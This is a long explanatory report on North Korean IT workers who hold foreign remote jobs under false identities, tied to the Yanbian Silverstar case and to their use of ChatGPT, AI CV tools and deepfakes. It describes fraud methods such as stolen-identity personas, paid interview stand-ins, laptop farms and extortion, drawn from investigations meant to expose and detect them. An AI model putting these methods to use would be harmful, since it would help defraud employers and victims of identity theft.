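# Yanbian and North Korean IT workers using AI for remote-job fraud

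## Yanbian and North Korea's overseas IT workers

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing its software developers in remote jobs with foreign companies under false names. Sanctions officials and journalists call these developers IT workers. The workers pose as freelancers in places such as Ukraine or Texas, but they work in teams of North Koreans, most often in China, and hand most of their pay to the state. In recent years they have begun using AI tools to get and keep these jobs.

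Yanbian, a Korean autonomous prefecture in China's Jilin province, is relevant because Yanbian Silverstar, one of the best-documented firms that employed North Korean IT workers, was registered there. The link between Yanbian and AI-assisted fraud has to come from separate sources, because most of the evidence about Yanbian seems to predate the spread of generative AI, and most of the evidence about AI concerns workers who live elsewhere or whose location investigators have not disclosed.

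### The prefecture

Yanbian is at the eastern end of Jilin. It borders Russia to the east and, across the Tumen River to the south, the North Korean provinces of North Hamgyong and Ryanggang. In 2022 it had 2.0155 million registered residents, of whom 35.7%, or about 720,000, were ethnic Korean, according to *延辺州の概況* (2023), a profile by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The number of ethnic Koreans living there is probably lower, since household registration in China also covers people who have moved away for work. The prefecture's population fell from 2.27 million in 2010 to 1.99 million in 2020, according to census totals collected by City Population, a statistics website.

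Korean and Chinese are both official languages in Yanbian, as 鄭 (2017) notes in *中国・延辺朝鮮族自治州紀行*, a study of the prefecture's history. Street and shop signs in the capital, Yanji, are in both languages, according to *China's Korean Autonomous Prefecture and China-Korea Border Politics* (2007).

Yanbian has several features that might attract a North Korean IT team, but the evidence for each varies. The most direct testimony concerns its closeness to North Korea. In December 2022 Daily NK, a news outlet with sources inside North Korea, interviewed a North Korean official who monitored IT workers in China. He said that the work needs only an internet connection, and that teams gather near the border because those far from home are hard to dispatch and manage. Liaoning and Jilin reportedly host the most. *North Korea Earns Foreign Currency Through a Shadow IT Industry* (2023), published in The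 Diplomat, brought the interview to a wider audience, but the magazine's editors could not verify it.

The border also offers a route for money. A former IT worker named Kim told Fortune (2025) that teams typically changed their earnings into US dollars where they worked, then delivered the money to headquarters in North Korea or to its representative abroad. The trip from Yanbian can be short. Hunchun, at the prefecture's eastern tip, has one official crossing into North Korea, which leads to the Rason Special Economic Zone, according to Sino-NK's *Smuggling and Border Security in Hunchun* (2026). A new road bridge opened there in 2016 and closed in January 2020 with the pandemic. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states that reports on breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea, found in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) that Rason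 is also one of three places where North Korea is building up a domestic IT workforce. None of this proves that cash from IT work crosses at Hunchun, where Chinese police and soldiers ran joint anti-smuggling patrols in November 2025.

The argument from language is mostly inference. Someone has to rent the office and sign for the company, and a Korean-speaking Chinese citizen can do both without an interpreter. *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), from the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI, describes two such arrangements. In one, a local person is the nominal head of a company that North Koreans control. In the other, the team appears on paper to work for a legitimate local firm, but does its own business and pays the firm a fee for the cover.

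In neighbouring Liaoning, for example, the MSMT traced the 15 members of a company called Kyonghung IT to the dormitory of a clothing factory near Dandong. The factory's owner is a Chinese citizen of Korean ethnicity. Yanbian has many potential partners of this kind, and at least some of its factories have employed North Koreans. Radio Free Asia's *Internal ledgers show how Pyongyang steals wages from its workers in China* (2026) reproduces a September 2017 photograph of North Korean workers at a garment factory in Hunchun.

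### Who sends the workers, and how a team operates

Almost every North Korean IT worker works for a government, party or military body in Pyongyang. That body usually acts through a front company, a firm whose ordinary business registration hides North Korean control. The workers it sends abroad form a delegation, a team from one North Korean organisation under a manager.

The 313 General Bureau sends the most IT workers abroad. It is part of the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees North Korea's weapons production. The U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI wrote in 2022 that the bureau deployed most of the overseas IT workforce, and the MSMT found in 2025 that it still had the most IT companies, including Yanbian Silverstar. The atomic energy ministry runs teams in Shenyang and Dandong. Kyonghung IT operates under Office 39, which manages foreign currency for the leadership.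 The defence ministry, the Ministry of State Security and the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service, also have IT workers.

Sources differ on whether these workers are also hackers. The US agencies thought in 2022 that IT workers normally did only ordinary development work, although some had used their access to help intruders. The official who spoke to Daily NK said that teams under the munitions and defence bodies sought large sums, including by stealing cryptocurrency, while intelligence-service teams prioritised spying. By 2025 the MSMT had concluded that IT workers carry out malicious operations and increasingly share methods with the state's hackers.

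Delegations are small, with 10 to 20 people according to the official. One defence ministry team in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, seems to have had at least eight. Its experienced workers taught newcomers technical skills and English before leaving. The manager is responsible for the team's results and must also supply the identity documents and payment accounts that the team needs to get paid.

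Each worker applies for jobs through a persona, which is an invented, borrowed or stolen identity. At Kyonghung IT, workers pasted their own portraits onto pictures of Chinese identity cards they had found online. Then they often looked up the real cardholder on sites such as LinkedIn and copied that person's career. A worker may have many personas at once. In late 2024, the security firm Mandiant tracked one worker who had at least 12 across Europe and the United States and used some of them to vouch for others.

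Even with a persona, a team still needs a facilitator, an outsider with real papers and a real location who lends an identity, hosts a computer, attends interviews or moves money. In 2023 a worker in Laos offered an American a share of his earnings to use the American's freelance account and have the American talk to clients. Other teams in Laos logged in to computers that facilitators kept in Ukraine, so that their connections appeared to come from there.

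If an employer insists on sending its own laptop, the facilitator may run a laptop farm, a home or office where the machines stay switched on for workers abroad to use remotely. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that four Americans had pleaded guilty to helping North Korean IT workers hold jobs at more than 136 American firms.

### Daily life

Kim and Reddy (2026) interviewed former IT workers for *Far from home*, an article on the specialist site NK Pro. They write that the posting offers young North Koreans with technical skills a chance to earn money that few careers at home can match.

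An official assigned to watch North Korean IT workers told Daily NK that they lived together in cramped apartments or offices and worked 18 hours a day or more. He said they could sometimes walk around a market before the pandemic, but could not go out at all after it began. He called the confinement the hardest part of the job for men in their twenties.

"I couldn't sleep and kept working," said Na Jeong-seok, a former IT worker selected for a posting to China, in an interview in Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers forced into brutal workloads, surveilled 24/7*. Workers got a salary only if they met strict quotas, and supervisors watched them around the clock. Kim, the worker who spoke to Fortune, said that during the pandemic he was often ordered to spread regime propaganda online as well. Both men's accounts came through the South Korean rights group PSCORE, so they are not fully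 independent of each other. But they agree on the main points with the Daily NK official, who had no obvious reason to make the programme look bad.

### Quotas and pay

The manager must ensure that each worker brings in at least $10,000 a month, according to the MSMT. Targets vary in practice, and one manager in Russia set goals ranging from $3,500 to $100,000. Kim told Fortune that his target doubled once remote jobs became plentiful.

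How many workers reach $10,000 is less certain. The MSMT, citing press reports, also gives $10,000 as the average monthly earnings of a worker abroad, but this matches the minimum target and may just be the quota reported as an average. The Daily NK official gave far lower figures: $3,000 to $5,000 in a good month, perhaps $500 in a bad one, and up to $20,000 for a whole team. He was talking about 2022, when by his account work was scarce.

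Payment records are a better check. Accounts linked to one delegation in Laos suggest that it earned between nearly $40,000 and just over $100,000 a month from March 2023 to June 2024. Four to ten people each meeting the $10,000 quota would earn that much, so the quota looks achievable for a competent small team, though not everyone may meet it.

Workers keep little of this money. One of the MSMT's member states reported that workers owe half their income to the organisation that sent them. The government takes at least another 5 to 10%, and superiors and partners also expect a share. Workers can be left with as little as 5 to 10% of the gross, and some have to make up the payments with their own money. The US agencies estimate that the state withholds up to 90% of the wages of North Korean workers abroad in general.

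Radio Free Asia obtained contracts and ledgers for garment workers, mostly from the first half of 2025, and concluded that the state takes around 90% of wages in China. In one case a Liaoning clothing company agreed to pay 3,500 yuan (about $525) a month for each skilled worker, but the manager reported only 2,600 yuan to headquarters. The outlet thinks the manager was probably building a slush fund. Its sources say that workers receive 100 to 300 yuan ($15 to $45). An IT worker who meets the quota and keeps 5% has $500. The deductions are just as harsh, but the IT worker keeps more than ten times as much money, which helps explain why people want the posting.

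### How many there are and what they earn

The MSMT estimates that in early 2025 North Korea had 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers in China, 450 to 1,200 at home and 150 to 300 in Russia. Laos had 20 to 40, and four African countries had a handful each. Cambodia also had some, but the team could not say how many. It estimates the total outside North Korea at 1,000 to 2,000.

Earlier figures were much higher. In 2023 the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions before it disbanded, estimated that between 3,000 and 10,000 IT workers were abroad. Part of the difference may reflect a real decline, since North Korea brought many workers home during and after the pandemic, China sent groups back in 2024, and more of the work now takes place inside North Korea. But one MSMT member state put the number abroad at 3,000, the bottom of the UN range, as early as 2021. Another reported that the number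 of teams abroad has kept growing, which is hard to reconcile with a steep fall in workers.

Differences in method probably explain the rest of the gap. The MSMT describes its count as conservative and limits it to what a wide body of reliable evidence supports, whereas the width of the earlier range, 3,000 to 10,000, suggests that nobody knew the real number. The newer figure is better read as a minimum than as proof that the workforce has collapsed.

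The earnings estimate also suggests that the worker count may be too low. The MSMT estimates that IT workers brought in $350 million to $800 million in 2024, modestly less than the year before. Its country figures add up to roughly 1,600 to 3,100 workers, including those in North Korea. If they all earned $10,000 a month for the whole year, the total would be about $195 million to $370 million, which barely reaches the bottom of the earnings range. Either there are more workers than the conservative count includes, or a minority of very high earners raises the total. The US agencies found that some workers made more than $300,000 a year. The two estimates also cover slightly different periods, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

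### Why a team would still go to China

According to the MSMT, an IT worker in Pyongyang may earn about as much as one in China. Workers abroad, however, have more reliable internet and easier access to banks and facilitators. Those in China often use bank accounts that belong to Chinese citizens, which obscures where the money came from. A team in North Korea depends more heavily on outsiders to get the job and send back the pay, and the whole arrangement can fail if one of them is arrested or has an account blocked.

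This advantage may be shrinking. North Korea is expanding its domestic IT workforce in Pyongyang and Sinuiju, which is across the Yalu River from Dandong, as well as in Rason. Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies have also worked to improve the country's internet service.

### The law

Two UN Security Council resolutions from 2017 make the overseas postings illegal. Resolution 2375 bars UN member states from giving North Koreans work permits unless the Council's sanctions committee approves. It also prohibits joint ventures with North Korean entities, including those formed by local businesses. Resolution 2397 required states to send home all North Koreans earning income on their territory by December 2019, subject to national and international law.

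The host country must send North Korean workers home whether or not they have lied to an employer, so a developer in Yanji who worked honestly under his own name would still have to leave. Developers in Rason, in North Korea, have no host country to expel them, and the MSMT regards North Korea's growing domestic workforce as a way around the sanctions. It maintains that this work also breaches UN resolutions because the revenue goes to weapons programmes.

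Resolution 2397 also covers the government minders who go abroad with the workers. The official who spoke to Daily NK was still working as a minder in December 2022, three years after the deadline.

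## What is documented in Yanbian

Most of the public evidence about IT workers in Yanbian concerns one employer, Yanbian Silverstar Network Technology. US authorities have pursued the firm since 2018 with sanctions, seizures of money and websites, and criminal charges against 14 North Koreans. Court documents describe in detail how the firm got its workers into American jobs. There is much less evidence about where in China those workers lived, or whether any remain in Yanbian.

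### The 2018 sanctions

On 13 September 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Yanbian Silverstar, its sister company Volasys Silver Star in the Russian port of Vladivostok, and Jong Song Hwa, the North Korean who ran both companies. The sanctions froze any property they had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with them.

Yanbian Silverstar was nominally a Chinese company, but Treasury concluded that North Koreans managed and controlled it, and that by mid-2018 it had earned millions of dollars from projects with Chinese and other companies, according to a statement reproduced in Cosmian News' *U.S. Treasury Department Targets North Korea*. OFAC (2018), the Treasury office that keeps the sanctions list, sanctioned the Russian sister company for exporting workers from North Korea and for operating in North Korea's IT industry. Washington had not previously used its power to sanction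 a firm for raising money through exported North Korean labour, according to FDD's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese and Russian IT Companies Funding North Korea* (2018), a brief from a Washington think tank.

The firm's entry in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* has two addresses in Yanji, the capital of Yanbian, one on Changbaishan East Road and the other in a science and technology park in the city's development zone. The entry also gives the company's Chinese registration number, 91222401MA0Y31E659, which includes Yanji's administrative code, 222401. One of the firm's seven aliases is Unsong Internet Technology Corporation. "Unsong" is the Korean reading of the Chinese characters for "silver star". The firm was still on the list in November 2025, but this is weak evidence that it was still in business, because an entry stays until Treasury removes it.

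The sanctions do not seem to have stopped the firm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charges conduct from April 2017 to March 2023, and about three-quarters of that period came after the sanctions. Every job that prosecutors describe began in December 2018 or later. This is not very surprising, because an American company that checked a new developer against the sanctions list would have looked up the persona's name and had no reason to search for Yanbian Silverstar.

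### The FBI inquiry and the fake companies

In August 2019 an American freelancer contacted the FBI. He had let someone overseas use his account on a freelancing platform, and had bought four cheap laptops that this person operated by remote desktop. According to *How North Korean Workers Tricked U.S. Companies into Hiring Them*, a Zero Day article based on FBI court filings, the American received $400 a month for the laptops and probably 15% of the income. Clients paid him, and he forwarded the rest to a bank account in China.

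The FBI used the developer's email address and other information to identify him as a North Korean living in China and working for Yanbian Silverstar. He earned $85,000 through the account between April 2018 and October 2019, or about $4,500 a month. That is less than half the $10,000 monthly quota, so a worker in his position would have needed other personas to meet it.

Agents also gained access to email and Slack accounts in which workers discussed the business, and ran undercover operations to get workers talking to people who were secretly helping the FBI. Agents identified websites for software companies that did not exist. Eden Programming Solutions listed its location as Fremont, California, and Foxy Sun Studios listed a San Francisco address that the FBI says is not real. Clients could hire developers through these sites, and workers could list the companies as past employers on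 their résumés. Someone had also registered a company in Wyoming under the name of one of them, Culture Box.

Some of the sites were carelessly made. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the charges, *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*, some office addresses were private homes and phone numbers had the wrong area codes. One site included the sentence "Nor, moreover, is there anyone who loves pain because it is pain". This is a translation of the Cicero passage behind "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that web designers use, so it looks as though somebody translated a template and forgot to replace the text.

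The US government seized about $1.5 million from the group in October 2022 and January 2023. It seized 17 of the group's web domains in October 2023 and had seized 29 in total by May 2024. The group was still creating new ones on 17 October 2023, when one of its managers registered a site for a company called Illusion Software. That registration is the latest dated act in the indictment and came seven months after the charged conspiracy ended.

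### How the firm placed a worker

A federal grand jury in St. Louis indicted the 14 North Koreans on 11 December 2024. All are charged with conspiring to violate sanctions and to commit wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, and face a maximum sentence of 27 years. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information about them and the two companies. No court has tested these allegations at trial, but many include exact dates and payments.

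Jong, whom prosecutors call the "mission representative", gave orders to a president at each company. Two delegation leaders under the president of Yanbian Silverstar helped manage at least 50 workers in China. The other defendants are four group leaders, who supervised the workers directly, and five ordinary workers. Managers tracked each worker's interviews, jobs and revenue, the payment accounts he had opened, and the Americans he had recruited. They also held "socialism competitions", with bonuses and prizes for the workers who earned the most.

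The case of Choe Jong Yong, one of the five workers, shows how a placement worked. In early 2021 he and four colleagues were ordered to use a list of 188 Americans' stolen names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers. That July Choe wrote a résumé for one person on the list, identified in the indictment only as R.W., and in September he applied as R.W. to a streaming technology company in Iowa.

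On 6 October, A.P., an American whom the group had been paying to attend interviews since 2019, attended the company's interview as R.W. and received $100. The company offered R.W. the job twelve days later. Over the next six months it paid about $95,000 into an account that Choe had opened in the name of J.H., another person on the list. Choe then sent $59,700 of it to accounts at two Chinese banks. The president of Yanbian Silverstar held several Chinese identity cards, some of which the group used to open or run its accounts in China.

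Throughout this period, Choe also worked for a children's mental health nonprofit in New York, posing as B.T., a Belgian who had accepted about $130 for the use of his identity. The nonprofit paid at least $158,000 over two and a half years and ended the arrangement only after the FBI told it who was behind the persona.

A stand-in could cost a lot if the employer wanted to see its developer regularly. In October 2021, two of Choe's colleagues agreed to pay A.P. about $1,000 a week to pose as M.A., whose identity they had stolen, at a software company in Oregon. The company paid about $59,000 before it ended the contract four months later. If A.P. received the full rate throughout, he would have made about $18,000, nearly a third of what the company paid.

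The group could still try to make money from a job after losing it. Sok Kwang Hyok, the group leader behind the M.A. persona, demanded $10,000 from the Oregon company and threatened to publish its proprietary information. When the company refused, he posted the material online, which cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a similar case, a faith-based nonprofit in Indiana paid $2,730, and the worker took its source code down.

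### What each worker earned for the firm

According to the indictment, the conspiracy brought in at least $88 million over the 72 months from April 2017 to March 2023, and the two companies employed at least 130 IT workers. That works out to roughly $9,400 per worker per month, just under the $10,000 that Jong allegedly expected from each of them.

This estimate covers both the Chinese and the Russian company, because prosecutors do not give separate totals. The $88 million and the 130 workers are both minimums. The headcount is probably the biggest uncertainty, since the 130 may include everyone who worked for the companies at any point in the six years. The estimate would be about $12,200 per worker per month if an average of 100 were working at any one time, and about $7,600 if the average was 160. The $88 million is revenue, so the companies still had to pay people like A.P. out of it.

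Even so, the estimate, like the payment records from Laos, suggests that the quota was within reach. It is well above what the North Korean minder interviewed in 2022 called a good month. Individual earnings must have varied widely. Choe's two jobs together paid about $21,000 a month while they overlapped. Another worker, Jang Chol Myong, made only about $2,000 from a California technology company before it noticed that someone was using his work laptop from China and dropped him.

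The US government's announced seizures up to the indictment total roughly $2.3 million, less than 3% of the alleged revenue. This includes two seizures in 2024 worth about $765,000 together.

### Whether the firm used AI

The indictment does not support two claims in SecurityWeek's *Fake IT Workers Funneled Millions to North Korea, DOJ Says*: that the indictment detailed the use of "AI-generated credentials", and that the workers' methods included "deepfake identities". The indictment mentions AI only in connection with Next Nets, one of the fake companies, which claimed to specialise in cloud computing and AI. The Justice Department's press release does not mention AI.

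Prosecutors describe older methods. Workers used forged driving licences, including one with M.A.'s personal details and Sok's photograph, and paid real people to appear on camera. SecurityWeek may have mixed in details from other cases, since AI was a common theme in reporting on North Korean IT workers by late 2024.

Yanbian Silverstar's workers may have used AI without prosecutors noticing or thinking it worth including. But chatbots are unlikely to have mattered much in the seven placements prosecutors describe. Six had ended by July 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the end of the charged conspiracy. The evidence is therefore far too weak to cite this case as an example of AI-assisted fraud.

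### Won Gil Su's company

Evidence of North Korean IT workers in Yanbian also comes from outside the US case. NK News' *North Korean IT workers are illegally making big money abroad*, apparently from 2020, includes a telephone interview with Won Gil Su, a Chinese citizen of Korean ethnicity. Won said he directed an IT company in Yanbian with "less than 10" people that still employed North Koreans after the December 2019 deadline for sending them home. Some had been in China as recently as the week before. He also said the Chinese government had "connected" his company with the workers, a claim that rests on his word. NK News found that the company, or one of its many aliases, claimed to have worked for Fox News and AOL.

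Won's testimony is useful because he had little to gain from telling a reporter that he employed people China was supposed to have sent home. It also gives some direct support to the idea that ethnic Korean business partners make Yanbian convenient for North Korean teams. It is unclear whether Won's company had any connection to Yanbian Silverstar. A staff of under ten is far smaller than the 50 or more workers prosecutors describe, but a small registered company could provide cover for a larger team.

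The interview followed up on a UN Panel of Experts report that found at least seven teams of North Korean IT workers still in Russia and China despite the deadline. The panel estimated that IT workers under the Munitions Industry Department had probably raised over $1.2 million in 2019. This now looks far too low, since Yanbian Silverstar belongs to that department and the $88 million in the indictment works out at almost $15 million a year for it and Volasys alone. The panel had probably counted only the income it could document.

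### Whether Yanbian is still a base

The evidence that Yanbian is a current base is fairly weak. The strongest is that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team still counted Yanbian Silverstar among the munitions department's IT companies in October 2025. This suggests the organisation has survived, but it could have moved its staff. Even for the years before 2023, the indictment places the workers in China without naming a city. The usual assumption that they lived in Yanji is based on the company's name and registered addresses.

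Daily NK reported in 2025 that North Korean IT workers in China usually settle in Shenyang, the capital of Liaoning province, or in Jilin province. Yanbian is in Jilin and would be an obvious choice, but a small team could also rent an apartment in one of the province's larger cities, such as Changchun.

Recent cases with a named city tend to be in Liaoning, where Shenyang is the best documented. The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* (2025) reported that Treasury sanctioned Shenyang Geumpungri Network Technology in August 2025, along with a Russian national, a North Korean official and a North Korean trading company. According to SecurityWeek, the Shenyang firm was a front for Chinyong, a North Korean IT company already under US sanctions, and its delegation of workers had earned over $1 million since 2021. Even if the delegation had only five members, that would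 be about $4,000 per worker per month, much less than the average for Yanbian Silverstar and Volasys.

After the MSMT's October 2025 report, the U.S. Treasury also sanctioned Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Company and its president, U Yong Su. According to Treasury, the company is based in North Korea but runs delegations in at least two Chinese cities, Shenyang and Dandong. The Record's *Treasury sanctions 8 for laundering North Korea earnings from cybercrime* reported that the same round of sanctions covered bankers who moved money for IT workers and hackers.

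Less of this evidence concerns Dalian, a port in southern Liaoning. The MSMT's case studies of IT workers in China include one on an animation studio there. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), in January 2025 Treasury sanctioned another Liaoning company, Liaoning China Trade Industry, which had allegedly shipped equipment to a North Korean weapons-trading department for its IT workers abroad. The department's two front companies in the same case employed workers in Laos.

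Dandong may be growing in importance. Daily NK's source in China said that about 100 IT workers, all men in their twenties and thirties, crossed into the city from Sinuiju in late August 2025, after training in Pyongyang and waiting months for the order to leave. The source said IT workers had mostly avoided Dandong because authorities there closely watch North Korean traders and labourers. The account comes from a single anonymous source, and its figures do not quite match, since Daily NK also reported that the workers were splitting into roughly ten groups of 15, which would make 150. But both Kyonghung IT and Korea Mangyongdae had workers in or near the city, so a new group there is believable.

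The overall number of North Korean workers in China is also rising again. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that China has 20,000 to 70,000 across all occupations, and that about 10,000 arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. The team highlights deployments through the Dandong customs area. People who enter there can travel on to other parts of China, so some could be working in Yanbian, but their entry point does not show where they ended up.

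On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced two arrests, the seizure of 187 devices and charges against 14 people accused of helping IT workers get American jobs (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). Two weeks later the Treasury sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians over similar schemes (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*). These numbers are evidence that the fraud is still going on, but they don't show how much of it, if any, takes place in Yanbian.

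## How AI is used to win and keep a remote job

These IT workers use AI at almost every stage of getting and keeping a remote job. They still depend on other people to provide a real identity and an address in the right country and, increasingly, to appear on camera. None of the AI cases with a known location is in Yanbian. The nearest involves a team in Shenyang and Dalian, in neighbouring Liaoning.

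Much of the evidence comes from security firms that sell protection against this fraud. They have a reason to make it look sophisticated, so their raw numbers are often more useful than their conclusions.

### Creating the persona

*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) follows a new recruit through her first weeks in the Liaoning team. McKenzie, an independent researcher, had gained the team's trust and been invited to its two Slack workspaces. The recruit went by Jasmine Bell, and ChatGPT produced her persona's whole biography, including a university, a home address and a five-minute introduction for interviews. The team also had a standard prompt for generating employment histories without US companies. McKenzie thinks this was to make the histories harder for a North American employer to check.

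The team had a workbook of about 1,200 female identities. Many seem to have been invented, since the birthdays were filled in before the names. But the workbook also held the bank details, identification numbers and credit scores of three real American women.

*People, Process, Personas*, by the American investigations firm Nisos, describes a larger team that built its personas mainly from real people's details. Nisos worked with law enforcement in 2025 and used one of the team's members as an unwitting source for several months. The team paid brokers $20 to $200 for each identity package or account. It altered the photographs on driving licences to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test, and its members used their personas to give each other references.

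Workers also use AI to alter photographs in online profiles and CVs, according to research by the security firm ESET, reported by Biometric Update. But a convincing photograph doesn't help much if the other documents are carelessly made. In February 2026 an Australian healthcare company suspected that three employees were North Koreans posing as Chinese. Huntress, another security firm, compared documents from two of them in *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*. The passports had issue dates one day apart and had been photographed eight minutes apart from exactly the same angle. Both workers' electricity bills contained the non-words "dlutter" and "hassic", and linked to the website of a power company in Arizona.

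Huntress could not determine where these workers lived. They were most active at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in North Korea but also falls within the working day in Australia and China. The camera's clock was three hours ahead of UTC, which matches Moscow but also Istanbul and Nairobi.

### Applying in bulk

In April 2025 the login-software company Okta published *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams*, a study of the online services that suspected North Korean workers and their facilitators used. The study lists AI tools that write CVs, test them against employers' screening software and fill in application forms. The facilitators also logged in to recruiters' software. Okta suspects that they posted fake vacancies there to study honest candidates' applications, but it could not see anything beyond the login pages, so it had to infer how people used each service. The study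 does not give the workers' locations.

The best measure of application volume comes from a team that Nisos infiltrated. From December 2024 to September 2025, up to 22 workers sent at least 166,893 applications, attended more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 offers (Nisos, 2026). Each worker averaged about 25 applications a day, including weekends, and the team received one offer for about every 2,200 applications, a rate of about 0.05%. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* gives this rate as 0.35%, which seems to be the rate from interview to offer.

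An earlier NBC News report, quoted in Slashdot's *How One Company Finally Exposed North Korea's Massive Remote Workers Scam*, gave slightly lower numbers for the same team. NBC counted at least 20 workers and 160,000 applications, and found that five American companies had employed members of the team. It also mentioned some evidence that the workers were in China. Nisos later concluded, with moderate confidence, that at least some were in Taraksan, North Korea, because three of them had referred to "Tarak" in messages. Both could be right, since Nisos thinks the team worked from several places.

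The Wall Street Journal followed a smaller team for over a year and obtained its browser records, emails and interview recordings. Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces* reported that the team applied to more than 1,000 American and British companies in just over three months and received at least nine offers. Its success rate was about 0.9%, nearly 20 times the Nisos team's. The rates aren't quite comparable, because this one is per company and Nisos's is per application, and a team that applies to one company under ten personas has ten chances of an offer there. The smaller team may also have chosen its targets better. Asia Business Daily does not give the team's location.

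A third group applied to over 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, probably using 22 invented personas. The security firm Recorded Future thinks the group's members were likely in China, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026).

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) warned that IT workers pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply manually to as many vacancies as they can, so a high volume of applications does not prove that AI produced them. The workers would have little reason to pay freelancers if AI tools handled applications well enough by themselves.

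An application tailored by AI can also look suspiciously good. The candidate who led Nisos to the team had applied for a job at Nisos with a résumé that matched the advertisement almost word for word. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the résumé listed tools that did not exist when the candidate claimed to have used them. The email address was brand new, and Nisos found several other résumés that contradicted the first.

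### Getting through the interview

Chatbots can help a candidate before and during an interview. In one recording the Wall Street Journal obtained, a worker asks ChatGPT software engineering questions just before a call. Members of the Nisos team had ChatGPT's answers on screen while they talked, and practised their accents with specialised apps.

The applicant to Nisos claimed to live in Florida. During the interviews, the applicant's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, so the interviewers asked how a made-up hurricane had affected the house. The applicant reported minor rain and wind.

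AI coaching does not seem to have made the team very convincing. The team needed about 285 interviews for each offer. Some of these were probably short calls with recruiters, and one vacancy can involve several interviews, but that would probably still be a poor success rate for an honest developer.

Some workers also use deepfakes, which can hide a face that investigators already know or let one person apply for the same job twice. In April 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how hard it is to make one. A researcher with no experience of image editing made a live deepfake in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. The face showed obvious faults when the researcher moved quickly or passed a hand in front of it, and the lips were slightly out of sync with the speech. The test is good evidence that a novice can make a deepfake cheaply, but much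 weaker evidence that it would get the novice a job, because Unit 42 did not try it on real interviewers.

Deepfakes have sometimes failed in real interviews. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Caught on Video Using AI Filters* reports that two candidates who had stolen the identities of Mexican engineers used AI face filters that visibly failed. A Polish AI company also interviewed two deepfake candidates and suspected they were the same person, who had become noticeably more confident by the second technical interview. These examples are biased towards failure, since an employer fooled by a deepfake may never find out.

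Other teams send a real person to interviews and meetings. One team recruited Jasmine, who spoke good English, as a "caller" to attend these while developers did the technical work. She had no technical skills and had never had an interview, yet within days of joining she was due to meet a client's chief executive. An accomplice may also appear on camera while the IT worker controls the accomplice's computer and completes the technical demonstration, according to *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

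Yanbian Silverstar's workers did something similar in 2021, when they paid an American to attend interviews. The FBI found that IT workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, verify false identities, and take drug tests or submit fingerprints. It attributes the increase to better detection by companies and pressure from law enforcement. If deepfakes reliably fooled interviewers, teams would have less need to pay Americans to appear on camera.

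### Doing the work

A worker with several jobs has to keep up several sets of conversations. Okta found facilitators using services that combine many personas' phone, email and chat accounts and translate and summarise the messages. The facilitators also logged in to general chatbots constantly, both during recruitment and after a worker was hired.

Okta concluded that AI lets "minimally skilled" workers hold software jobs long enough to make money for North Korea. Its data cannot really establish this, because good programmers use chatbots too, and a login record does not show whether someone asked for help with a difficult bug or for the entire program.

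Teams also have human help with the work. In the Nisos team, each worker managed one to four personas. Sometimes the worker attended meetings and wrote the code. At other times an American attended the meetings, or the worker passed the coding to an outsider whom the team called a "bidder". The FBI reports that such subcontracting is increasing. IT workers hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, for a fraction of the salary and keep the difference.

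Some workers take on jobs they do not know how to do. Two members of the Liaoning team billed a client's customers for work involving Auth0, a login service, although one had told colleagues he had no experience with it. McKenzie's account does not show whether he learned quickly, asked a chatbot or found somebody else to do the work.

Employers may notice the fraud at this stage because the worker leaves traces every day. The FBI says IT workers almost always take data out of the company, since most must record their screens to prove to their managers that they are working. Huntress found browser extensions for English translation and pronunciation on the computer of one suspected worker, who had also put links to weekly Zoom meetings on a public website.

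### Laptops and pay

A facilitator still has to receive the employer's laptop and connect hardware that lets someone abroad control it, because AI cannot do this physical work.

In one Huntress case from August 2026, a financial company's new laptop joined a home Wi-Fi network and was connected to remote-control hardware just over four hours later. The company had already received a warning from another security firm. The employee had been reluctant to appear on camera and had refused to show the room.

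Nisos saw inside a laptop farm by sending a specially prepared laptop to the applicant's delivery address. Through the laptop's camera, its investigators saw a closet full of machines. About 40 devices were on the network, and around 20 were in use.

From about 2021 to October 2024, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two Americans from New Jersey, ran a scheme that used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get IT workers jobs at over 100 US companies. It raised more than $5 million for North Korea. Kejia Wang supervised at least five facilitators, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. The two men also set up shell companies to receive the workers' pay. In 2023, Kejia Wang travelled to Shenyang and Dandong to discuss the scheme with people there, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean.

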